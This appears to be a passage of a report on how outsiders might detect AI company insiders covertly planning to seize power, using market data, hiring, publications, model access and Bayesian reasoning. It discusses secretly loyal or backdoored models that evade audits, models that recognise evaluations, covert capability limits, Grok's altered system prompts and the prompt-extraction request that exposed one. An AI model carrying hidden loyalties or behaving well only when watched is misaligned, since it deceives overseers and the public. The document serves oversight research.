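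Using declassified documents, the economists identified the days on which American officials had secretly authorized a coup or part of the planning. They then compared each company's stock with the rest of the market:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement

If the market rises 1 percent and a stock that normally moves with it rises 4 percent, the stock's abnormal return is 3 percent. For a company that had lost all its property to nationalization, the average abnormal return was 9 percent over the four days after an authorization and more than 13 percent over 16 days. The authorizations moved prices more in total than the coups did. In Cuba, where the operations were badly executed and widely known, the economists found no effect.

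The most natural explanation is that people who knew about the plans bought shares or tipped off others who did. But the study doesn't identify the traders, and the result is an average over a small number of events.

Nobody could have found the pattern at the time, because the researchers needed to know the dates of the authorizations, which stayed secret for decades. Without those dates, an analyst would have to treat every unexplained jump as suspicious. Suppose that an ordinary stock's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 percent a day. Over four days that becomes:

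1.5 percent × √4 = 3 percent

A jump of 9 percent is then three standard deviations, which happens by chance about once in 740 four-day periods if returns follow a bell curve. An analyst who watched 500 companies for a year would expect about 43 jumps of that size in 500 × 63 = 31,500 such periods, even without any coup. Real stock prices make extreme moves more often than a bell curve predicts, so there would probably be more. For a company that had lost only a quarter of its property, the expected effect would be about 2 percent, which an analyst could not tell from noise in a single case.

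The method would be harder still to apply to an AI company. The economists knew in advance which companies would gain from each coup, but it isn't clear whose shares would rise if a few executives secretly planned to take over a state. Even a jump in the company's own shares could come from a good model or a new contract. A plot that used AI systems for most of its work might also involve fewer people who could trade on the secret than a Cold War coup, which involved officials, intelligence officers and businessmen.

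### Bets before secret operations

On a prediction market, people bet directly on events. A contract might pay $1 if a president leaves office by a certain date and nothing otherwise, so a price of 7 cents implies a probability of roughly 7 percent. Anyone can watch the trades on Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, because they take place on a public blockchain, but traders can use accounts without their real names.

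In the days before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, a new Polymarket account bet about $32,000 that he would soon lose power. It made a profit of more than $400,000. The trades were visible before the operation, but they looked like a long-shot bet and attracted wide attention only afterwards.

In February 2026, Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian who had allegedly used classified information to place Polymarket bets on military operations.

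If someone with secret knowledge moves a price by trading, the price is partly a leak, even though the trader reveals no document and may not mean to warn anyone. Because the information still comes from an insider, a prediction market cannot replace insiders who talk. It may still reveal something about a plot whose members are too loyal to inform on it but would bet on it for profit.

A prediction market also has to exist on the right question. Traders can bet on whether a president will leave office, but there is unlikely to be a contract on whether an AI company's executives have planted a secret loyalty in a military system. Small markets are easy to manipulate. A group with a few hundred thousand dollars could push a price down to make its plan look less likely, or cause so many false alarms that people stopped paying attention.

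### Private companies and unknown owners

Much of this evidence depends on a company having to report to shareholders. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing and was now considering 2027. Until it publishes a prospectus, outsiders must rely on what it chooses to announce, what its suppliers disclose and what its investors leak. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, but its spending is part of a much larger total that also covers search and advertising.

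Owners of smaller companies can be harder to identify. The Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 US law, required most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned or controlled them. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. Police and other investigators lost a quick way to find out who was behind an unfamiliar buyer. Open-source analysts had never had access to the register, which was closed to the public, but they now had one fewer authority to take a suspicion to.

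Some states let people form a company without naming the owner in any public document. A group could use one company to rent a warehouse, another to import equipment and a third to pay guards. With some luck, an analyst might connect them through a shared address, lawyer or telephone number. Even then, there may be an innocent explanation, as there probably is for the unfamiliar name on the Omaha permit.

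Even perfect records of ownership and purchases would not reveal the diversion of cloud computing the company already rents. The company's monthly cloud bill would stay the same, so the supplier would have no new contract to report and the lender would have no new loan to report.

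## Hiring, departures and missing publications

A group can divert a company's chips to a secret project without a new contract, but somebody has to decide what to run on them. If the company's current staff lack the skills or would refuse to do the work, the group needs other people. Outsiders can often see whom a company wants to hire, who leaves, and which of its scientists stop publishing.

### Reading job postings

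A company has to describe a job well enough to attract people who can do it. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted the openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026 by type and searched the descriptions for clues to future products. For example, OpenAI wanted a software engineer for the camera of a battery-powered portable device, a researcher to make AI models run on the device itself, and an operating systems engineer familiar with custom chips. Denain and Hutcheson inferred that OpenAI was planning a portable product with a camera and its own AI chip.

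Sales and related work accounted for 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Research accounted for 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, or 3 percent of its total, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research.

Five recruits for a secret project would be hard to pick out among those 50 openings. A single posting for a "Research Engineer" might lead to one hire, ten or none, so even the number of new researchers is uncertain. Bernard's *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real* reports that some employers advertise jobs they are not trying to fill. A company also doesn't have to advertise sensitive jobs at all. xAI had 27 public openings for people to produce and label training data, while its rivals tend to outsource such work or recruit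 for it less visibly.

Job postings can be more useful for locating facilities. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined six companies and found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was hiring for data center operations in Inner Mongolia. That would help satellite analysts narrow their search, though Inner Mongolia is larger than France and Germany combined.

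The same 1,604 postings contained nothing about renting chips abroad, which Chinese companies could do to get around American export controls. This is weak evidence that they weren't doing so, because a company can sign a lease without hiring anyone. Similarly, Denain and Hutcheson found no openings for chip design at Anthropic and described it as having no chip project of its own, but according to a headline in The Information, it was in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip. Either the plan was newer than the postings or Anthropic had started work without advertising jobs.

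Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. An analyst can use it to see when a job first appeared and to read the description after the company has taken it down. Reading all the postings no longer takes much work. The newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* describes how one person did it over a holiday with an AI coding tool.

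### Jobs for weapons experts

In January 2026 a reader sent the journalist Alex Konrad an Anthropic posting for a "Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives." Candidates had to know how explosives can spread radioactive material in a dirty bomb. In *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, Konrad (2026) called such listings "potentially troubling," but added that the details made clear that the new manager would help stop AI models from making such a bomb easy to build. OpenAI was looking for someone to lead its research on chemical and biological risks.

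By July, Anthropic had 32 openings for work on explosives, nuclear weapons, cybercrime and other harms, according to Axios' *Help wanted*. A spokesperson said the company hires experts in sensitive fields to test its models before release, and names the exact harm in the job title to reach the right candidates.

The company's explanation is much more plausible than a plot. Several competitors hire for the same purpose, and a group that wanted to build weapons would have little reason to advertise for a weapons expert under that title. But such a group would need much the same knowledge. An expert who tests whether a model can help design a weapon learns how well it can do so. Executives could later ask for that knowledge for another purpose, and the job posting would be the same whether or not they did.

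### How Georgy Flerov noticed the missing papers

The best-known inference from missing publications concerns the atomic bomb. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. After the German invasion, Flerov trained as an air force engineer but kept arguing that the Soviet Union should resume nuclear research. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project.

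Flerov first wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, with calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. He proposed a meeting on nuclear research and warned that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

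Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. By October 1941 it had the text of a report by Britain's MAUD Committee on the military use of atomic energy, according to *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history of the institute where Flerov had worked. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in Britain. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) recounts that on September 28, 1942, the government ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium and report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible. Flerov's inference was right, but the stolen documents probably influenced the decision more.

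The government also acted late, 21 to 27 months after the first trace, even with help from spies. That trace was the disappearance of open uranium papers, which Дьяков and Гуревич date to the middle of 1940 and Kovalchuk and colleagues date to the end of that year.

Still, missing papers would have been much harder to fake than a stolen report, because so many physicists would actually have had to stop publishing. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the British had planted the information from England.

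Flerov could draw his conclusion because nuclear physics had been a busy, open field, and its researchers had no commercial reason to stop publishing at the same time. But the silence began with physicists who feared nuclear weapons, not with a bomb project. According to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret*, they first tried to restrict publication in the spring of 1939, and their self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year later. So in 1940, missing papers were better evidence that physicists feared a bomb than that anyone was building one.

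The same reasoning could have misled an American reading Soviet journals. Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work. Anyone who noticed the gap in publications might have suspected a Soviet bomb project more than a year before the government ordered one.

### Silence for commercial reasons

Missing publications are harder to interpret at companies that could profit from secrecy. John Ioannidis, a Stanford scientist who studies how research is done, pointed out in 2015 that Theranos, a blood-testing startup that later turned out to be a fraud, had published no peer-reviewed research. Ioannidis's team has since looked at all 317 AI startups that had been worth more than $1 billion at some point up to 2025. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许悦, 2026) reports that more than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. A rule that treated this as suspicious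 would flag at least 159 companies.

Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, explains that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies gain little from revealing a technical advance. Another researcher cited Google's 2017 paper on the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody paid Google for them. Many AI companies also publish results on their blogs, which Ioannidis did not count.

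Flerov's method works only for people who normally publish, because only their silence is noticeable. By Ioannidis's count, just 8 of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The company could move hundreds of others to a secret project without leaving a gap in the journals.

Companies also disclose less about their models than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their largest systems. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A group planning a power grab would want the same restrictions and could also cite trade secrets to justify them.

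Many researchers expect even less openness. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. But interviewees mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities, which a plotter would have to suppress.

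A change in the subjects a company publishes on might be more informative than a general decline in publishing, and outsiders can measure it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six universities, using 1,178 safety and reliability papers drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release. An analyst could use similar counts to look for a subject that one company stops publishing on while its rivals continue.

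Companies stop publishing on subjects for many reasons, though. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) searched 180 OpenAI publications and found that the word "policy" was most prominent from 2017 to 2019 and then declined. That decline is poor evidence that OpenAI had started a secret policy project. It would be more worrying if a company suddenly stopped publishing on methods for detecting secret loyalties, but even then the researchers might have joined a competitor.

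### Departures and transfers

Outsiders can follow many staff movements through professional networking sites, affiliations on papers, and farewell messages. A farewell message that contains inside information is a leak, but the departure itself is a signature. A departure could matter if someone leaves because they refuse to take part in a plot, or because its leaders have pushed them out.

AI companies are growing so fast that total headcount hides small staff movements. Fortune (2026) reports that research and engineering staff grew by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic, 97 percent at OpenAI and 27 percent at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic's rate, a staff of 1,000 becomes 2,520 within a year. If 20 of them moved to a secret project, an analyst who counted employees could not tell.

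Well-known people are easier for outsiders to track, but they have ordinary reasons to leave. Fortune describes a string of prominent exits from DeepMind, where some researchers had expected to work in a research lab and then had to build products for Google.

Several simultaneous departures from one team seem more informative. In May 2024 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led the team covered by OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, resigned in the same week. Outsiders could reasonably suspect a problem with the team, but they could not tell from the resignations that it was short of chips. Sutskever had also taken part in the board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive six months earlier, which suggested a different explanation.

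Chance alone also produces clusters. Suppose that a team has 50 people and 15 percent of them leave each year, independently of one another. It then loses 0.625 people a month on average, and the probability that four or more leave in the same month is:

1 − e^(−0.625) × (1 + 0.625 + 0.625²/2 + 0.625³/6) ≈ 0.4 percent

Across 100 such teams, this would happen about five times a year. The real number is probably higher, because colleagues often leave together to start a company, and a stock market listing can let many employees start selling their shares on the same day.

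Which team people leave may matter more than how many leave. A plotter would have most to fear from the people who control access to models, review security logs or test them for hidden behavior. If most of these people left within a few weeks, outsiders would have good reason to ask who had taken over their work, though an ordinary dispute about safety could cause the same departures.

### When AI systems do the work

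All of these signatures depend on a secret project needing people. The number falls as AI systems take over more of the work:

people needed = total work × (1 − share done by AI)

A project with enough work for 200 people needs 20 if AI does 90 percent of it, and 2 if AI does 99 percent. Plotters could find 20 people among the existing staff without posting a job, and might do the work of 2 themselves. Hiring therefore gives outsiders less evidence as the danger grows, because the AI systems that make hiring unnecessary also give a small group more power.

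Automation has not yet made AI companies stop hiring. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. That measures how much the agents do rather than how many people they replace, and the staff figures in Fortune show companies expanding quickly. For now, a leading AI company that suddenly stopped recruiting researchers would stand out.

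The company would stand out even more if it dismissed its researchers. In California, an employer that lays off 50 or more people within 30 days must usually give 60 days' notice, and the state publishes these notices. Transfers can become public too. The blog Roughly Daily links to a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had dismantled the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as part of a change in strategy. That example suggests a company can have a business reason for breaking up even a famous team, and it would have an obvious business reason if AI systems had replaced its researchers.

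A group could avoid layoffs and conspicuous transfers by not replacing people who leave, but this is slow. A department of 200 that loses 15 percent of its staff each year still has about 120 people after three years. To empty it within months, the group would have to dismiss or transfer most of the staff, many of whom would soon update their public profiles.

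## Changes in who can use which models, and in how the models behave

A group that relies on AI systems instead of staff needs a model that obeys it, and it gains most if nobody else has one as good. Outsiders can therefore look for a growing gap between a company's internal and public models, narrower access to the strongest models, and changes in how the public models behave.

Outsiders can check public models far more often than internal ones. Anyone can question a public model at any hour, and software can check price lists, terms of use and lists of available models every day. Outsiders learn about internal models mainly when the company chooses to describe them, which may happen only a few times a year.

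### The gap between internal and public models

Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a released model produces evidence whether or not its developer wants it to. Users report problems, researchers run tests, journalists investigate and competitors make comparisons. A model that stays inside the company produces no such evidence, so outsiders know only what the company discloses. A bill in the US Congress would let officials demand a company's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to investigate.

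The argument is slightly too strong, because an unreleased model can leave traces when it acts on the outside world. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Mills mentions hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased OpenAI model, and a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The hack is the more interesting trace, since no company would stage one to show off. But the victim of a hack doesn't see which model was behind it. When Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during tests, the company itself disclosed that one of them was unreleased, SiliconANGLE reports.

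The most precise dates come from system cards, the documents in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and safety tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an early version entered internal use on February 24, 2026. Anthropic published the card 42 days later, on April 7, but did not put the model on general sale. It released a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on June 9, 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began. OpenAI had kept GPT-4 in house for longer, but progress was faster in 2026, so each month of early access probably meant a larger lead in capability.

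In a risk report of August 14, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it did not plan to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5," Anthropic's strongest released model at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covered the period to July 15, so its information was a month old when published. SiliconANGLE puts the interval between such reports at three to six months. A model that staff began to use on July 16 might therefore stay out of them for four to seven months. Anthropic's previous report, from February, covered no model stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, though Mythos Preview entered internal use that month.

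Between disclosures, analysts can extrapolate from benchmark scores:

lead in months = lead in points ÷ points gained per month

*The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about 8 points, or four months, on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That implies a rough pace of 2 points a month. If a company released its last frontier model three months ago and has kept up this pace, its internal model should be about 6 points ahead of the released one.

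The assumption about pace is the weak part. Anthropic used its own version of the index to fit one line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones, up to Mythos Preview. The recent line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the earlier one ended. If a company secretly sped up by the same factor, three months of work would put its internal model 11 to 26 points ahead, which is 6 to 13 months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic attributed its acceleration to advances by human researchers, not to help from AI. It acknowledged that it could say least in public about the most direct evidence for this, because the details were sensitive.

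Some gaps would not show up in most benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the model has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only trusted partners can use. The two get similar scores on most tests. But when a screening program detects a request to Fable 5 about hacking, it passes the request to the older Opus 4.8, so the public gets much weaker help. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. A plotter might want such a version, which would not have to be any smarter than the public one.

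### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. It said it limited access because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Attackers would have valued the same skill, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. It also said its formal safety policy had not required the restriction, so the decision was up to its leaders.

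OpenAI made a similar choice in August, slowing the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release Astra broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

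According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic gave a more routine reason for not releasing Model 2, saying that it trains many exploratory versions without intending to release them. Staff still used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

On November 24, Mills reported a more alarming reason why Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their strongest internal models. Insiders said the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

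Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it he announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. He also revealed a delay in training, which Lotz (2026) reported under the headline *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first phase of training, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

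The release pause widens the gap between internal and public models, while the training delay slows the growth of that gap. Outsiders can date the announcement, but they would struggle to confirm the delay, because chips that aren't pretraining a new model may be running experiments instead.

| Stated reason | Case | What a covert plan might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers could misuse the model | Mythos Preview, Astra | Executives keep the best hacking tool for themselves |
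| The model is only a research version | Model 2 | The research version does the group's secret work |
| Alignment and security must improve first | Anthropic's training delay | The group uses the chips in the meantime |
| Filters against misuse aren't ready | Anthropic's release pause | Customers wait while the group uses the model without filters |
| Other developers might build dangerous systems | Hidden limits in Fable 5 | Rivals fall behind while the company's own research continues |

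Withholding a model is weak evidence of bad intent, because the public could see much the same thing whether the stated reason was true or false. This is especially so when two leading competitors do it in the same year. For Mythos Preview, there is also some evidence for the innocent explanation, because Anthropic gave access to outside testers, including government organizations, and a plotter would have had little reason to invite them. Even *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes essay that warns against such delays, says that a large gap might be the best protection against some misuse in the near term, because it gives defenders an advantage.

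A group plotting to seize power might also not withhold its models. It has to sell secretly loyal systems to ministries and armies in order to plant them there. It might release its model widely and keep only an unrestricted version for itself.

Lost access would be more worrying if it affected the people who check on the company. System cards usually describe outside testing, so analysts can compare one card with the next and ask why a government tester is no longer listed. Even then, a dispute could be the cause. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Officials' access to leading models changed within a day, but the customer ended the relationship, and both sides argued about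 the reasons in public.

### How users noticed changes to Grok

The closest real cases in which outsiders caught an insider's change to a public model involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers many questions in public posts on X, Musk's social network. Much of its behavior depends on a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the company adds before the user's question.

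On February 23, 2025, a user posted one of those instructions, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to eWeek, the instruction came to light when someone asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it was following. The answer alone might not have revealed the change, because Grok still called Musk "a notable contender" in the conversation that Euronews (2025) describes.

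Chatbots sometimes invent instructions when people ask for them, so it mattered that xAI confirmed this one. Its cofounder Igor Babuschkin responded the same day and blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, Fortune (2025) reports, and xAI removed the instruction. Euronews then checked and found that it was gone. That version of Grok had been out for about a week, so the instruction had probably been active for no longer than that.

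Users could read the instruction only because xAI let them. In a post that Latin Times reproduces, Babuschkin wrote that the company left its prompts unprotected because it believed users should be able to see what it asked Grok to do. A group with something to hide could protect the prompt or train the preference into the model's weights, where there would be no text for users to read.

The change in May was much cruder, and anyone could notice it. Gizmodo quotes xAI's statement that someone made an unauthorized modification to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. For a few hours that day, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

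xAI gave its explanation late the next day. The change had bypassed the company's code review, but xAI did not disclose who had made it, Neowin reports. Outsiders had found out within hours that something was wrong, and they never learned from the company who was responsible. In a covert power grab, that person's identity would matter more than the wording of the prompt. The cause of other odd behavior also stayed unclear. When Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll, xAI did not clarify whether the same modification was to blame, according to The Decoder (2025).

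After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, according to IT-Online. This gave users limited help in July. On July 8, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. The same day, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, some of which xAI deleted.

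On July 12, xAI apologized and said the main cause was an update to code upstream of the chatbot. According to xAI, the update was active for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. People who read the published prompt had found a different, plausible cause.

In the same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on contested subjects such as Israel and Palestine. They could see this because the app displayed its searches. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. If that is right, nobody deliberately gave the model this preference, so even open deference to a company's owner is poor evidence that someone intended it.

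### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In 2026, Anthropic made a more deliberate hidden change, which outsiders learned about from a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card. The model would give weaker answers to some requests about building frontier AI, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers objected within hours and that Anthropic soon said it would make the limits visible. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was increasing an imbalance of power, because it would keep using its top model for the same research.

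Without that paragraph, the limits might have lasted much longer. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or 3 requests in 10,000. For a 95 percent chance of triggering the limits at least once, someone who sent ordinary requests at random would need about this many:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0003) ≈ 10,000

That person would then have to recognize that one mediocre answer had been deliberately weakened. A tester who asked only about AI development would trigger the limits far sooner, but would need a reason to suspect that the model was limited on that subject.

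Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and quicker to introduce (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same reasoning would appeal to anyone planting a secret loyalty. Two days after the release, Anthropic replaced the system card's description of the original limits and recorded the revision in a changelog, so analysts who rely on these cards would benefit from keeping copies.

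### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Most software reaches a model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns an answer. The user cannot see which model is behind it. A language model's answers are partly random, so two different answers to the same question don't prove that the model has changed. Testers have to compare many answers.

*Model Equality Testing*, presented in 2025 by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, describes one way to do this. Testers send each prompt several times to both the API and a reference copy of the model. They then measure how much the two sets of answers differ and compare the result with the differences that chance alone would produce. With about ten answers per prompt and the threshold set for 5 percent false alarms, the test had a median detection rate of 77 percent across a range of alterations. The researchers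 applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave detectably different answers from Meta's own version. The likely reasons are ordinary ones, such as compressing a model to save money.

Anyone can download Llama, so the testers had a reference copy. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has a reference copy of Claude or GPT, so testers can only compare those models' current answers with ones they collected earlier. This comparison can reveal a change, but it can't show whether the model was sound to begin with.

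Frequent testing also multiplies false alarms. At a 5 percent rate, a daily test would produce about 18 a year:

365 × 0.05 ≈ 18

If testers reacted only to two positive daily results in a row, they could expect about one false alarm a year. A lasting change that each test had a 77 percent chance of catching would still have a 98 percent chance of setting off the alarm within a week, if the daily results are independent. Deciding what the change meant would be harder, because companies often update their models openly.

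Testers can monitor speed and price more cheaply, as often as every few minutes. Smaller models usually produce text faster and cost less to run, so a sudden jump in speed at the same price may mean that a company has substituted a smaller model, which would free compute for other purposes. New chips, better software or lower demand at night can also increase speed.

### Loyalties that rarely show

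A secret loyalty could escape all of these tests. They compare only the answers that models give to the testers' own prompts. A model might behave differently only when it sees a certain phrase or works for a certain ministry, and otherwise answer just as an unaltered model would. Comparing new answers with old ones would not help either if the loyalty was there at release.

A tester who doesn't know what to look for may need a very large number of requests to find a hidden behavior. If one request in a million triggers it, the tester needs about 3 million random requests for a 95 percent chance of triggering it at least once. A popular model's users together send far more than that, but each of them sees only a few answers. Grok's users could compare its strange replies because they were public posts. Officials working with a secretly loyal system would probably see its answers in private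 and have nothing to compare them with.

NDTV reports that Anthropic expects narrowly targeted bad behavior, such as a backdoor that someone plants by poisoning the training data, to be "especially difficult to catch." This fits the low detection rate among auditors who could only question the first secretly loyal test models. More capable models may make the problem worse. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 often recognized that it was being evaluated and did not always say so. A secretly loyal model with that ability could behave well whenever it suspected an audit.

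A model the company never releases has no public API for outsiders to test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Epoch AI examined Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, but only because Anthropic gave them access. Developers save many versions of a model during training, some without safeguards, and outside testers cannot tell whether they have received the version that executives use.

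## When weak signals add up to a justified alarm

Suppose an analyst notices in one quarter that an AI company's compute costs have grown faster than its revenue, that it has held back a new model, and that it is hiring for jobs it barely describes. Each sign has plenty of innocent explanations. Whether the three together justify an alarm depends on how common covert power grabs are, and on how much more often these signs appear together at a company with a plot than at one without.

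### Three weak signals and one strong one

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines these quantities:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each signal

The prior odds express the base rate, which is how often something occurs in general, before the analyst has seen any evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a signal is if a plot is under way than if there is no plot. The posterior odds are the odds after the analyst takes the evidence into account.

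Nobody knows the base rate of covert power grabs at AI companies, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Let the prior odds be 1 to 1,000, and let each of three independent signals be three times as likely with a plot as without one:

1/1,000 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/1,000

Odds of 27 to 1,000 are a probability of 27 ÷ 1,027, or 2.6 percent. The three signals have multiplied the odds of a plot by 27, but the company is still almost certainly innocent. A single signal with a ratio of 100 would, on its own, raise the odds further than all three, to 100 to 1,000, a probability of 9 percent. All four signals together would raise the odds to 2,700 to 1,000, a probability of 73 percent.

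The result depends heavily on the prior. After the three weak signals, an analyst who started with odds of 1 to 100 reaches a probability of 21 percent, while one who started with odds of 1 to 10,000 reaches 0.3 percent. The two could agree on every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether to be worried.

Signals that fail to appear also count. Suppose that each signal has a 30 percent chance of appearing with a plot and a 10 percent chance without one. Its absence then has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. If the analyst checked ten such signals and found only three, the calculation becomes:

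27/1,000 × (0.7 ÷ 0.9)^7 ≈ 4.6/1,000

The probability falls below half a percent. Someone who publishes the three hits without mentioning the seven misses makes the case look almost six times as strong as it is.

Strong signals are rare. No signal can be more than 100 percent likely during a plot, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by its probability at an honest company. A ratio of 100 therefore requires something that happens at no more than 1 in 100 honest companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to powerful models in 2026. If even a third of honest companies would do that, the ratio for restricting access is at most 3.

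### Signals with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, so that one signal doesn't make another more likely either among honest companies or among companies with a plot. Signals at an AI company often aren't independent. A company with a classified government contract might assign more chips to the work, stop talking about it, and recruit people with security clearances. A new product or a security upgrade could also raise compute use, secrecy and hiring together.

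In the extreme case, the three signals always appear together, in 30 percent of plots and at 10 percent of honest companies. Seeing all three then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3, the same as seeing one. The odds of a plot are 3 to 1,000 instead of 27 to 1,000, or a probability of 0.3 percent.

Real cases probably lie in between. The analyst has to estimate how much evidence each signal adds beyond those already counted. If hiring has a ratio of 3, secrecy multiplies it by only 1.5 given the hiring, and compute use multiplies it by 1.2 given both, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4. That gives a probability of about 0.5 percent.

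An analyst who learns of a contract that would explain the signals should give them less weight, because they would then be likely with or without a plot. Executives planning a power grab could exploit this by starting during a genuine expansion. Two estimates of a company's compute also deserve little more weight than one if they rely on the same news report.

### False alarms on a watch list

Now suppose that a monitoring group follows 5 companies, checks 20 indicators at each, and accepts a 5 percent chance per month that an indicator will go off for no sinister reason:

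5 × 20 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms a month

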